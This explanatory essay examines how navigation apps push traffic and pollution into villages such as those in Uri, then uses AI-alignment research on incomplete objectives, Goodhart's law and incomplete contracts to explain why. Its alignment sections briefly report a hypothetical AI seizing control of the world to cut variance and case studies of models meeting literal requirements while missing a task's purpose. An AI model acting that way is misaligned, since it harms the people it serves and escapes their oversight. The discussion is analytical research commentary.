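In the third stage, the pollution spreads through the air. With wind left out, as in the main runs, the concentration $C$ of a pollutant changes over time according to

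$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial t} = D_x\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial x^2} + D_y\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial y^2} + \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left(K_z\frac{\partial C}{\partial z}\right) - \lambda\,(C - C_{\text{bg}}) + S$$

Here $S$ is what vehicles emit at that point. The terms with $D_x$, $D_y$ and $K_z$ describe sideways and vertical mixing, which carries pollution from dirtier air into cleaner air. The term with $\lambda$ removes some of the fine particulates above the background level $C_{\text{bg}}$, and it is zero for the other pollutants.

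In the fourth stage, the researchers took home locations from an artificial population modelled on the Swiss one and looked up the concentrations of the three pollutants at each home. They converted the concentrations into points on a US air quality index, added up the points, and subtracted the 34.8 points that background pollution alone gives. The remainder is each resident's excess from the simulated traffic.

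On the busy Saturday, the average excess was highest in Wassen, where a motorway exit leads into the village, followed by Silenen and Gurtnellen, where the cantonal road runs between the houses. Erstfeld and Göschenen had low scores on both days because most homes there lie away from the corridor. In Erstfeld at six in the evening, carbon monoxide was high along the road but barely above background at the houses, so a map of emissions would have misrepresented the harm.

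Schattdorf, the largest village, had about the same excess on both days because residents' weekday trips replaced Saturday's holiday traffic. On the quiet Wednesday, its average excess was roughly double Wassen's. If the model's estimate of local trips is right, a ban on through traffic would therefore improve the air much less in Schattdorf than in Wassen.

One test in Schattdorf might seem to favour navigation apps. At eight in the evening on the busy day, nitrogen dioxide at people's homes was highest when no vehicles could change route. It fell when 5% of vehicles could do so every six minutes, and the pollution largely cleared from a cluster of streets in the south-west of the village. Raising the share to 10% or 15% made no further difference, probably because the vehicles with a faster option had already taken it.

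The test was a single run in one village, and it involved a different kind of rerouting from the one residents protest about. The simulated vehicles were already in Schattdorf and couldn't leave the modelled area, so they could only spread out over its parallel streets. The test therefore doesn't show whether the village would have cleaner air if those cars had stayed on the motorway. Villages with one main road also have few parallel streets to spread traffic over.

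The rest of the model also has serious limits, which Zeiter and colleagues describe. The main runs leave out wind, although winds in mountain valleys strongly affect where pollution goes. The model treats all nitrogen oxides as nitrogen dioxide, which may overstate nitrogen dioxide at the roadside by a factor of three or four. The researchers tuned the mixing rates to produce plausible concentrations and had no independent measurements to check the results against, so they warn that the absolute values have no physical meaning. Correcting for nitrogen dioxide didn't change the order of the villages, but the conclusion about which pollutant mattered most no longer held.

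The study also lacks a model run of the busy day with the diverted cars kept on the motorway. It compares the busy day with a quiet one instead, so it doesn't show how the diversion itself affects air quality. The model is reasonable evidence that exposure depends on how close the traffic passes to homes, but it can't show how much illness the detour causes.

### What a causal study would need

To measure an app's effect on traffic, crashes, noise or house prices on a street, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the app. Studies that do this for local harm seem scarce, and none of the accounts from New Jersey, California, Virginia or Uri contains such an estimate. The companies are best placed to make one, because they have records of the routes they recommended and where their users then drove.

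Outsiders have to work with poorer data. The Swiss federal roads office tried travel-time data from private suppliers, but the Bundesrat calls the results sobering because the data covered too few vehicles for reliable conclusions about queues and delays. Mobile phone records also have limits. In *Future Directions in Human Mobility Science*, Pappalardo, Manley and colleagues (2024) warn that phone ownership is skewed towards people who are wealthier, younger, male and better educated, and that a single rural antenna often covers 100 square kilometres or more. At that resolution, a car on the A2 can't be told apart from one in the village beside it. Location data from smartphone apps are more precise, but an app can influence where its users go, and researchers have trouble detecting that influence in the data.

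A study of public transport shows that causal research on navigation apps is possible. Google Maps added real-time tracking of buses and trains to different transit systems at different times, so researchers can compare systems that already had the feature with those that did not yet have it. This helps to separate the feature's effect from general trends such as fuel prices. In *Navigating Change*, Jerch, La Nauze and Peng (2026) used the roll-out across 128 transit systems and found that ridership per person was 14% higher three years after the feature was added. Survey data on commutes showed the same pattern and indicated that commuters had switched from cars. The effect was largest in the most complicated transit systems, where passengers have most to gain from an app. The researchers describe their evidence of better air quality as only suggestive.

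This is a working paper, but its design is much stronger than anything available on side-street traffic. The method is hard to copy for driving directions because an app that covers a city usually covers all its streets, leaving none for comparison. Local restrictions on through traffic, such as those in Leonia, New Jersey, and Fremont, California, come closer to an experiment. Traffic counts from before and after a restriction could show how many drivers had been passing through, but they wouldn't separate app users from drivers who already knew the way.

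### Flight paths over Phoenix

Responsibility for a change in flight paths is easier to establish. In September 2014 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced satellite-based departure routes at Phoenix Sky Harbor airport, as part of a national programme to make air traffic safer and more efficient. Departing aircraft had previously fanned out, spreading their noise over a wide area, but with satellite navigation each aircraft follows almost the same line over the ground as the one before.

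Suppose 200 identical aircraft a day fly over ten strips of land, with 20 over each. If they all move to one strip, nine strips become quiet and the tenth gets ten times as many flights. The average sound level there rises by

$$10\log_{10}\frac{200}{20} = 10 \text{ decibels}$$

which most people would hear as roughly a doubling of loudness. The aircraft make as much noise as before, but exposure now depends on who lives under the one line. Over farmland, a narrow path could spare almost everybody. In Phoenix, the new routes crossed residential and historic neighbourhoods, and people there began to complain as soon as the flights started.

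The city and several neighbourhood groups sued. In August 2017, in *City of Phoenix v. Huerta*, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the FAA's approval of the routes had been arbitrary and capricious. The majority found that the agency had not properly consulted the city or assessed the effects on historic areas and parks, and set the approval aside. The case is strong evidence that the planners neglected people on the ground, but much weaker evidence of how badly the noise affected them, because the judges were deciding whether the FAA had followed the law and didn't have to measure lost sleep or illness.

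### Who gains and who pays

Drivers who take a faster route benefit most obviously. Others gain without using an app, including drivers in a shorter main-road queue and people on streets that lose traffic. Waze told WAVY that it reduced congestion by spreading cars across public streets, and that this promoted safer driving because bumper-to-bumper traffic often raises the risk of accidents. That may be right for the main road, but Waze gave no crash figures in its statement and didn't address the risk to people walking along Sullivan Boulevard, where there is no pavement.

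The losses fall mainly on people who live beside the shortcut or depend on it for local trips. A commuter can decide whether saving a few minutes is worth a more awkward drive, but a resident of Haywood Avenue gets the queue whether or not they use Waze. The two groups overlap. People in Uri also drive on the motorway, and in Schattdorf their own trips account for much of the modelled exposure on an ordinary weekday.

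Public authorities pay for much of the work to protect these places. Google responded to complaints in Virginia Beach by saying that cities could install speed humps or change speed limits, and that its routing would then take these into account. The city had already installed speed tables on Sullivan Boulevard at its own expense. In Uri, the federal roads office plans to rebuild the junction at Göschenen, partly to keep diverted traffic out of the centres of Göschenen and Wassen. The canton estimates that construction will cost about 20 million francs, of which it will pay two million.

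## Why can a neglected cost grow as the optimiser improves?

A village street can stay quiet for years because few drivers know that it is faster than the main road. An app with an incomplete map or no live speeds does not send drivers there either. Once the map includes the street and the speeds are up to date, the app recommends it whenever it saves a minute, and the residents lose that quiet. The objective function has not changed, but the software has become better at minimising it.

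The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it optimises over, the system will often push any unconstrained ones among the rest to extreme values. The result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly what he asked for.

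A fastest-route search counts only travel time, so trading away any amount of quiet to save one second improves the score. A strong optimiser finds nearly all of these trades, including many that a weak one misses.

The claim is less obvious when a system has a modest target. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, compares an AI system that makes as many widgets as possible with one that aims for exactly 15. The second seems to have no use for extreme measures. But if random events affect production $v$, and the system loses points for the square of its distance from 15, its expected score is

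$$\mathbb{E}\big[-(v-15)^2\big] = -\mathrm{Var}(v) - \big(\mathbb{E}[v]-15\big)^2$$

The system can therefore raise its score by making the variance unusually low. In the essay's hypothetical, a powerful AI takes control of the world to do this. No route planner could do that, but the same arithmetic applies to roads. Suppose a delivery company wants its vans to arrive after exactly 15 minutes. The main road takes 15 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 5, so its expected penalty is 25. A back street takes 16 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 1, so its expected penalty is 2, the variance of 1 plus the square of the 1-minute delay. The software sends the vans down the back street, past the houses, even though that route is slower on average.

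### Speed and quiet on one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of Russell's claim in a model. The model has a person, who stands for any designer, and a robot, which stands for any AI system. The state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers called attributes, each measuring something the person values. No attribute $i$ can fall below a floor $b_i$. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ rises whenever any attribute rises, so the attributes draw on the same limited resource. The person's utility $U(s)$ also rises with every attribute.

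The person can't write down all $L$ attributes that matter, so the robot gets a proxy objective that depends on only $J$ of them. The robot changes the world gradually and stays within the resource limit. In the long run, it brings the proxy to its maximum, or keeps raising it forever if there is no maximum.

Suppose a town has 10 units of road space to divide between two attributes, speed ($s$) and quiet ($q$). The true utility is $\sqrt{s} + \sqrt{q}$, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The town starts with 4 units of each and 2 unused, and the optimiser's objective includes only speed.

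| State | Speed | Quiet | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Unused space goes to speed | 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| Quiet starts to shrink | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| Back to the starting utility | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Speed at its maximum | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| Best possible division | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

At first, optimising speed makes the town better off, because the robot is using space that nobody else needed. Anyone who checked the results at that stage would see the improvement. After that, every gain in speed makes the town less quiet. The score keeps improving up to 10, but once speed passes 9, the town is worse off than at the start.

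Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem explains why quiet ends at zero. If the robot's changes settle at a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum there. If quiet were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed space to raise speed, so the state wouldn't be final.

An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when optimisation is guaranteed to cause one. The guarantee is that, for any level of utility $u$, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to $u$ or below (at least repeatedly, if the proxy never settles), provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. This holds if and only if, for every $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world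 far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$.

They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. The sensitivity of an attribute is

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

or the utility gained by spending one more unit of the resource on it. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and falls towards zero as the attribute grows, if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if an increase in an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

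In the town, the loss is limited because quiet can't fall below zero, and with all 10 units in use, utility can't fall below $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16. If natural logarithms replace the square roots, the loss has no limit. Utility is then $\ln 4 + \ln 4 = 2.77$ at the start and 3.22 at the best division, which is still 5 and 5. It falls to −2.30 when quiet is down to 0.01, and to −11.51 when quiet is down to a millionth. Between those last two points, the robot raises speed only from 9.99 to just under 10, an improvement that no driver would notice.

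The two versions have the same proxy and the same best division, and differ only in the value of the last bits of quiet. Logarithms suit something people can't do without, such as sleep. Square roots probably suit ordinary traffic noise better, since a street can hold only so many cars.

### Fixing the rest, or checking often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a remedy in which the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. In the town, quiet stays at 4, speed rises to 6, and utility reaches 4.45, almost the best possible. Any gain in the proxy is now a real gain. But the rule also preserves bad starting points. If the town had started with only 1 unit of quiet, the robot would stop with speed at 9 and quiet at 1, for a utility of 4.00. The rule is also hard to implement, because the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it. Impact penalties,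 which penalise an AI system for changing its surroundings, are an attempt to do this.

The other remedy is to let the person change the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot sacrifices a lot of quiet for a tiny gain in speed before the first check. The safest choice would be to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it gives up an omitted attribute only when it needs the resource to raise the proxy.

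With an efficient robot, the person can choose as the proxy the attributes to which utility is currently most sensitive, so that small improvements in the proxy raise utility. Suppose the town starts with 2 units of speed and 8 of quiet, for a utility of 4.24. An extra unit of space adds about twice as much utility when used for speed as when used for quiet, so the person tells the robot to raise speed. At 5 units of each, utility is 4.47 and equally sensitive to both, so the person should switch the robot off. If the robot runs until there are 8 units of speed and 2 of quiet, utility is back to 4.24, and if it continues, the town ends up worse off than it started.

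The guarantee therefore requires the robot to be slow compared with the person's reactions, and routing does not fit this condition well. Google's predictor uses speeds from two-minute windows, whereas residents of Haywood Avenue said their traffic problem had lasted about two years.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the person puts only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot trades one for the other while everything else stays fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state if utility is concave (roughly, extra units are worth less and less) and the constraint is convex (each extra unit uses at least as much of the available resources as the last). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this requires the difficult assumptions of both remedies. The person also has to know how much every attribute matters at each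 step, so the method can't account for a harm that nobody has noticed.

### When the premises fail

The theorem covers every incomplete proxy, but only in a world that meets its conditions, and real roads often don't.

The goods may be complements, meaning that one helps to produce the other. Suppose cars turning out of busy side streets hold up the main road, so that speed can't exceed twice the level of quiet. A robot that maximises speed now stops at 6.67 units of speed and 3.33 of quiet, because it keeps only as much quiet as speed requires. Utility is 4.41, which is higher than at the start, even though the objective leaves out quiet. This breaks the model's assumption that $C$ rises with every attribute, because more quiet can now make more speed possible.

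The omitted good may not compete for the resource. If the fastest route is a ring road far from any house, speed can rise to 10 while quiet stays at 4, and utility reaches 5.16. But this outcome depends on luck, and it could disappear when someone builds houses beside the ring road or opens a faster street.

The optimiser may also be weak or have few options. Route searches are exact, so in one sense a navigation service is already as strong as an optimiser can be, but it can choose only among existing roads. It can't widen a village street. Once enough cars use that street, the route becomes as slow as the motorway and the app stops sending more. This usually halts the damage before the street is full. The more worrying improvements give the software more to choose from, such as newly mapped streets, live speeds and more drivers who follow the app.

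In Cornacchia and colleagues' simulations of heavy traffic, emissions in Milan kept falling as more cars followed Google Maps, but in Rome they fell at first and later rose above the level without the app. Higher adoption is different from a better search, but the results suggest that a city's roads and traffic affect which pattern appears.

### Goodhart's law

Social scientists noticed the same difficulty before AI researchers did. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces Goodhart's law to the observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later extended the law to measures of any kind. In her version, once people start aiming for a particular score, it becomes a less reliable guide to what they wanted to measure.

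In the town, speed was a good measure of wellbeing while there was unused space. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal doesn't establish that the choice with the highest proxy value is also best for the goal. The correlation describes situations people have already seen, and an optimiser may choose one they haven't. The paper also warns against assuming that every proxy eventually becomes harmful or that more optimisation always hurts. Designers therefore have to test a measure under as much optimisation as they intend to apply.

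David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, whom both this paper and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law:

- **Regressional:** Choosing the highest score also selects for errors in the score. If several routes really take the same time, a search picks the one whose time the predictor has underestimated most.
- **Extremal:** A relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones, as it does between speed and wellbeing in the town.
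- **Causal:** The measure goes along with the goal without producing it. Streets with low speed limits may have few crashes because they are narrow, in which case new signs on a wide street would achieve little.
- **Adversarial:** Other people exploit the measure. Residents could report false crashes to make an app avoid their street.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes two things that can happen among the options scoring above some threshold on the proxy as that threshold rises. Under weak Goodhart, the correlation between proxy and goal among those options shrinks towards zero, so further optimisation becomes useless. Under strong Goodhart, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does damage. The heavier the tail of the proxy's error (the more common very large errors are) relative to the tail of the true goal, the closer the system gets to strong Goodhart. A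 city could therefore use a slightly wrong objective for years without much trouble if the errors are always small.

### How much would a designer have to specify?

A natural response is to write a better objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information a safe objective would need. It covers consequentialist objectives, which score a system on outcomes regardless of how it achieves them. The designer has a true reward between −1 and 1 for each outcome, but can give the system only a proxy. The system then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest expected proxy reward.

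They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between two baselines. The higher baseline is the best result a system can get when it knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the result when a highly capable system pursues an arbitrary objective. This is far worse, because the system can rearrange the world but has no reason to do so in a way that suits people.

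Their main theorem says that, to reach the threshold, the proxy $\hat r$ must contain at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

Here $\bar V$ is the average true reward from pursuing the best arbitrary objective, and $\bar\sigma$ is its standard deviation. The function $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the probabilities of two weighted coins are, and it grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome. The number $p$ is the chance that a capable system could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. When $p$ is small, any single safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designer needs to list about $1/p$ safe outcomes.

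If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001 and $p$ is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is a manageable amount, about the size of a photograph. But for software that runs an energy grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured the quantities for a real system.

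The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one gives no information about the others. This is false of roads, where 501 cars an hour past a school are about as bad as 500. A second version of the theorem lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the list would still be long, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. Both versions require the designer to fix the proxy before the system learns about its environment, so neither covers a designer who keeps correcting the proxy.

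Even under their assumptions, a poor objective can be useful to a limited system. They prove that, for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some level of optimisation beat the harmless baseline, provided that luck alone makes some uninformed policies better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. It matches the town example, where an optimiser that stopped at 6 and 4 did some good. The proof shows that such a level exists but not how to find it.

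### Wouldn't a capable system know what people meant?

Many researchers doubt that advanced AI will fail in this way. One objection is that a system clever enough to transform a city would surely understand that nobody wanted speed if it meant losing all sleep. Melanie Mitchell, one of the sceptics Marklund and colleagues cite, gave a 2024 talk called *Debunking the "dumb superintelligence" myth*.

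The usual reply is that a system can predict a cost without being designed to reduce it. Suppose a navigation service adds a model that perfectly predicts how many people each car's noise will wake. If the predictions aren't included in the edge costs, the software doesn't use them to compare routes, so the search returns the same route as before.

The objection is stronger for a system whose task is to do what people mean, because a better grasp of what people want then leads to a higher score. But designers still have to turn "what people mean" into something they can train a system on. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies suggesting that models trained on internet-scale data can still meet a task's literal requirements while missing its purpose.

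In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell argues against putting a fixed set of values into a machine, because getting them exactly right is so difficult. He wants machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as uncertain and incomplete. For routing, it matters a great deal whose preferences the machine learns, since a score learned from drivers' choices, like Google's, leaves out the preferences of people asleep in homes along the road.

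## Why do designers leave these costs out?

Navigation companies know that residents complain about their routes, because officials and reporters have told them. They could have several reasons for leaving the harm to residents out of their edge costs, and each reason requires a different remedy. Sensors would help if a company lacks data, but not if it is afraid of losing customers to a rival.

### What phones record

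Google automatically receives traffic data from phones with location collection switched on, so every trip helps set the edge weights for later trips at almost no extra expense. The phones don't record that a lorry woke their owner, or that their owner walked a longer route because a road was too frightening to cross.

*Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) argues that data often represent whatever is easy to capture. A company that sincerely wants to repair a harm may find that the data it needs don't exist.

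Difficulty of measurement is a weak excuse for leaving out noise. Noise depends mostly on the number, type and speed of vehicles, so a company with traffic data and a map of homes could estimate it roughly. Fear is harder to estimate because people avoid the streets that frighten them. A street where no car has ever hit a pedestrian may be safe, or it may be so frightening that nobody walks there.

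Even a rough estimate of an omitted cost could help a lot. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) considers an idealised company that wants to benefit society but is slightly wrong about what the benefit is. (The title stands for protective optimization technologies, which are tools for resisting a system from outside.) For a class of benefit functions with a single smooth peak, the loss to society grows roughly with the square of the error. Suppose that 100 cars an hour is the best level of traffic for a street, all things considered, and that $x$ cars an hour cost society $(x-100)^2/100$ euros. A company that aims for 110 causes a loss of 1 euro an hour, and one that aims for 120 causes a loss of 4. A company that ignores the effect on the street and sends 500 cars causes a loss of 1,600. The general result covers only small errors, and leaving noise out altogether is a large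 error, but the result suggests that a crude noise figure could be much better than none.

Economists have a less obvious remedy for costs that nobody can measure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that if an employer can measure only one of a worker's tasks, it may be better to weaken the reward for that task. For example, a teacher on a fixed salary has less reason to neglect creative problem-solving than a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. A navigation service could similarly keep drivers on the main road unless a side street saves at least five minutes. In the village example, the shortcut saves three minutes, so the service would stop recommending it without having to measure the noise.

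### People who never open the app

A driver gives a navigation service feedback just by driving. Overdorf and colleagues note that Waze has no explicit way to get feedback from people affected by its routes who don't use it.

The way engineers plan software makes these costs easy to leave out. Bellenguez and colleagues explain that students learn to specify an application through use cases, which describe how someone interacts with it. For a navigation app, typical use cases are searching for a route and reporting an accident, and the main actor is the driver or a passenger. Residents who never open the app don't interact with it, so a list of use cases can be complete without them.

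According to Overdorf and colleagues, some residents have worked around this by acting as users and falsely reporting road closures and heavy traffic on their own streets so that Waze would send drivers elsewhere. These reports make the map less accurate for everyone and give the company no information about what is wrong with the route.

The obvious remedy is a proper channel for complaints. It would favour neighbourhoods whose residents have the time and organisation to use it, but the company could check each complaint against its record of the cars it had sent there. A channel is useful only if the company acts on what it learns. The mayor of Piscataway said state officials had already contacted companies such as Waze, without success.

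### Losing drivers to a rival

Drivers use a navigation service largely to save time, so a company that routes them around the village may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose two services, A and B, each earn 10 million euros a year and must decide whether to recommend the village street or avoid it. If only one recommends it, that company takes 4 million euros of business from the other. Avoiding the village earns a company goodwill worth 1 million. The table shows what each company earns, in millions of euros, with A's earnings first.

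| | B recommends the village | B avoids the village |
|---|---|---|
| A recommends the village | 10, 10 | 14, 7 |
| A avoids the village | 7, 14 | 11, 11 |

A earns 3 million more by recommending the village, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore recommend it and earn 10 million, although they would earn 11 million if they both avoided it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If goodwill is worth $g$ and the business at stake is worth $s$, avoiding the village changes a company's earnings by $g - s$, so a company will avoid it only if $g$ is larger than $s$. A rule binding both companies would remove $s$ from the calculation, and in this example both should welcome it.

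Restraint by one company might not help the residents. If A's drivers stay on the motorway, the village street is emptier and therefore faster, which attracts B's drivers. If B has enough of them, they will fill the street until it is as slow as the motorway again. A will then have given up 3 million euros without reducing the number of cars in the village.

The real value of $s$ is uncertain and may be small. BGR's *5 Reasons Why Some Users Dislike Waze* reports that aggressive shortcuts are among the more prominent complaints from the app's own users. A nominally faster route may require the driver to cross a busy four-lane road from a side street. Waze has added an optional setting, Personalized Navigation, which factors in the routes a driver has preferred in the past. This could keep some traffic off side streets, but only where drivers already dislike them. A commuter who habitually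 cuts through a neighbourhood would presumably still get that route.

Competition is also weaker than in the two-company game, because Google owns Waze. A driver who leaves Google Maps for Waze is still Google's customer. Even a company with no rivals would have little reason to protect the village if it gained no goodwill by doing so. Competition can therefore explain only why a company that already wants to protect residents holds back.

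Overdorf and colleagues criticise AI safety researchers for treating such harms as accidents or poor design. They think a company may have deliberately chosen a harmful objective because it is profitable, and they support this with press reports about several companies. These reports make it reasonable to suspect Waze of this, but they don't show what its managers intended.

### An objective is an incomplete contract

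Even a company with every reason to protect residents would have to specify what each street needs. Kulynych and colleagues doubt that Waze could afford to account for all those needs, even if it knew them.

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contingent contract would state what an agent receives for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives of AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons. The table applies five of these reasons to routing.

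| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In a routing objective |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | Nobody thinks of the hurricane | Nobody thinks of snow on a back road |
| Cost of drafting | A clause costs more to write than it seems to be worth | Engineers would have to study every street |
| Terms nobody can check | A court can't verify what happened | The company has no data on fear of crossing |
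| Planned revision | The two sides expect to renegotiate | The company expects to update the app |
| Completion by a third party | A judge will settle disputes | Towns will change their roads |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how badly an incomplete objective can turn out, yet people routinely sign incomplete contracts without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the difference with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has learned to carry them across an empty room. When a vase of water appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person would walk around the vase, even if their contract also mentioned only boxes.

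The person does this because the contract includes more than its written terms. Courts and customs add implied terms, including one against breaking the employer's things. Someone who ignores that term may lose the job, get a bad reputation or have to pay for the vase, and will probably feel guilty as well. The robot's reward function has no implied terms.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to give AI systems a similar source of norms. A system would need to predict which actions a community would treat as wrong and count those actions as costs. They don't want designers to build in a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. Nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes contained medical equipment that injured people urgently needed. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument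 to large language models. A complete contract for such a model would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output, which is infeasible.

The contract analogy fits some routing harms better than others. A chauffeur told to hurry will still slow down near children, since a crash or a complaint could get them fired. But a quiet detour through a village breaks no law, and the residents don't know who the drivers are. The driver who used Sullivan Boulevard as a cut-through openly told reporters about it. As Bellenguez and colleagues observe, nobody can hold one user responsible for the combined effect of thousands. An AI system that perfectly predicted which actions a community would punish might still send cars through the village, because communities rarely punish drivers for taking a shortcut.

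### Where the designer draws the boundary

The scope of an optimisation problem is what the designer counts as part of the problem. In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) sort the mistakes that leave people outside that scope into three categories taken from the sociologist Robert Merton: ignorance, error and immediacy of interests.

Designers may leave out a cost through ignorance, error or immediacy of interests. In an example of ignorance, a company gives its staff fixed times to visit the water cooler, to cut waiting, without realising that conversations there build trust and spread ideas. The proposed remedy is to add the costs and benefits of those conversations to the objective. Error means relying on a false assumption, as when a company trains a hiring tool on past decisions and assumes that they were unbiased. The proposed remedy for this is a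 constraint that keeps each group's hiring rate at 80% or more of the highest group's. Immediacy of interests means pursuing quick benefits and neglecting later harm. A company that discounts heavily to raise its quarterly sales may teach customers to stockpile and wait for the next discount, so its objective should include the long-term welfare of everyone affected.

Nokhiz and colleagues give no examples about routing, but two of their categories, ignorance and error, are easy to find there. Designers show ignorance when they don't know that a road passes a school, and error when they assume that a recommendation has no effect on traffic. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that the same case can fit different categories depending on the context.

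The classification has no clear place for the village shortcut, where the company knows about a harm and considers it somebody else's job to prevent it. The company is no longer ignorant once the mayor has complained, and it hasn't made a false assumption about travel times. The harm isn't delayed either, because the noise arrives at the same time as the saving but falls on someone else.

### The operators' defence

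Google and Waze took roughly that position in statements to WAVY in 2018. Google suggested speed humps and new speed limits, which left the decision to the authorities responsible for the roads. Waze said public streets are for all citizens to use. It described itself as one tool a town can use against congestion, along with speed bumps and traffic lights, and offered to share its data with local governments for free. It said it had helped a business district in Boston retime its traffic lights, which cut congestion by 18%.

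There is a strong case for this division of labour. An elected council knows its streets, and residents can vote it out. If a private company decided which public roads outsiders may use, it would be governing without anyone's consent. It might also protect the neighbourhoods that complain most effectively and send the traffic to the others. Bellenguez and colleagues warn that an app can harm local businesses and deepen poverty by steering drivers away from areas it rates as unsafe.

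Changing the road also solves the problem of the two competing services. A speed hump slows both companies' customers equally, along with drivers who know the shortcut without an app, so neither company loses business by taking it into account. The town has to do little to inform the companies. Google says that local governments are an important source of data for the speed limits on its maps, such as the default of 25 miles an hour in residential areas of California. Even if the map is out of date, the companies will see from live speeds that cars have slowed down.

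Lowering the speed through the village from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour adds 48 seconds to each kilometre. The shortcut saves three minutes, so the village would have to slow 3.75 kilometres of road to cancel that saving. If the motorway queue then grew from 16 minutes to 20, the shortcut would be faster again.

### Testing the defence on real street maps

Kulynych and colleagues tested how far slower streets could protect real towns. They assumed that Waze sends drivers through a town whenever that is quicker than staying on the highway. They then looked for the cheapest set of streets to slow down:

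$$\min_{\mu}\ \sum_{(x,y)} c(x,y)\,\mu(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad t(\mathbf{e}) \ge t^* \text{ for every path } \mathbf{e} \text{ through the town}$$

Here $\mu(x,y)$ is 1 if the town slows the street from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. The cost $c(x,y)$ is the length of that street, $t(\mathbf{e})$ is the time to cross the town by path $\mathbf{e}$, and $t^*$ is the time on the highway.

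It takes about 4 minutes to drive through Leonia, New Jersey, so without any changes, Waze would start sending cars there when the highway slowed to about 31 miles an hour. If the town could add 25% to the travel time of the chosen streets, Waze wouldn't send cars there until the highway slowed to 26. Adding 75% would lower that speed to 19. Lieusaint, a larger town in France, starts to receive traffic when the highway slows to 16 miles an hour, and adding 75% lowers that to 10.

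Slower streets can therefore keep traffic out in ordinary congestion, but not on the worst days, when the highway stops completely and the route through town is faster however much the town slows its streets. The Gotthard corridor has its worst trouble on such days. Slower streets also make residents' own trips longer every day. In the simulations, this effect was larger in Lieusaint than in Leonia.

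The burden arises because a fastest-route search responds only to time. To make the search account for noise or danger, a town has to make the affected roads slower, which also delays buses, ambulances and the people it wants to protect. Putting up a sign to ask drivers to stay out of the village wouldn't affect the search. A legal ban could, if the company entered it in the map as a constraint, but towns aren't free to ban whomever they like. Kulynych and colleagues note that Leonia's closure of its streets to outsiders turned out to be illegal.

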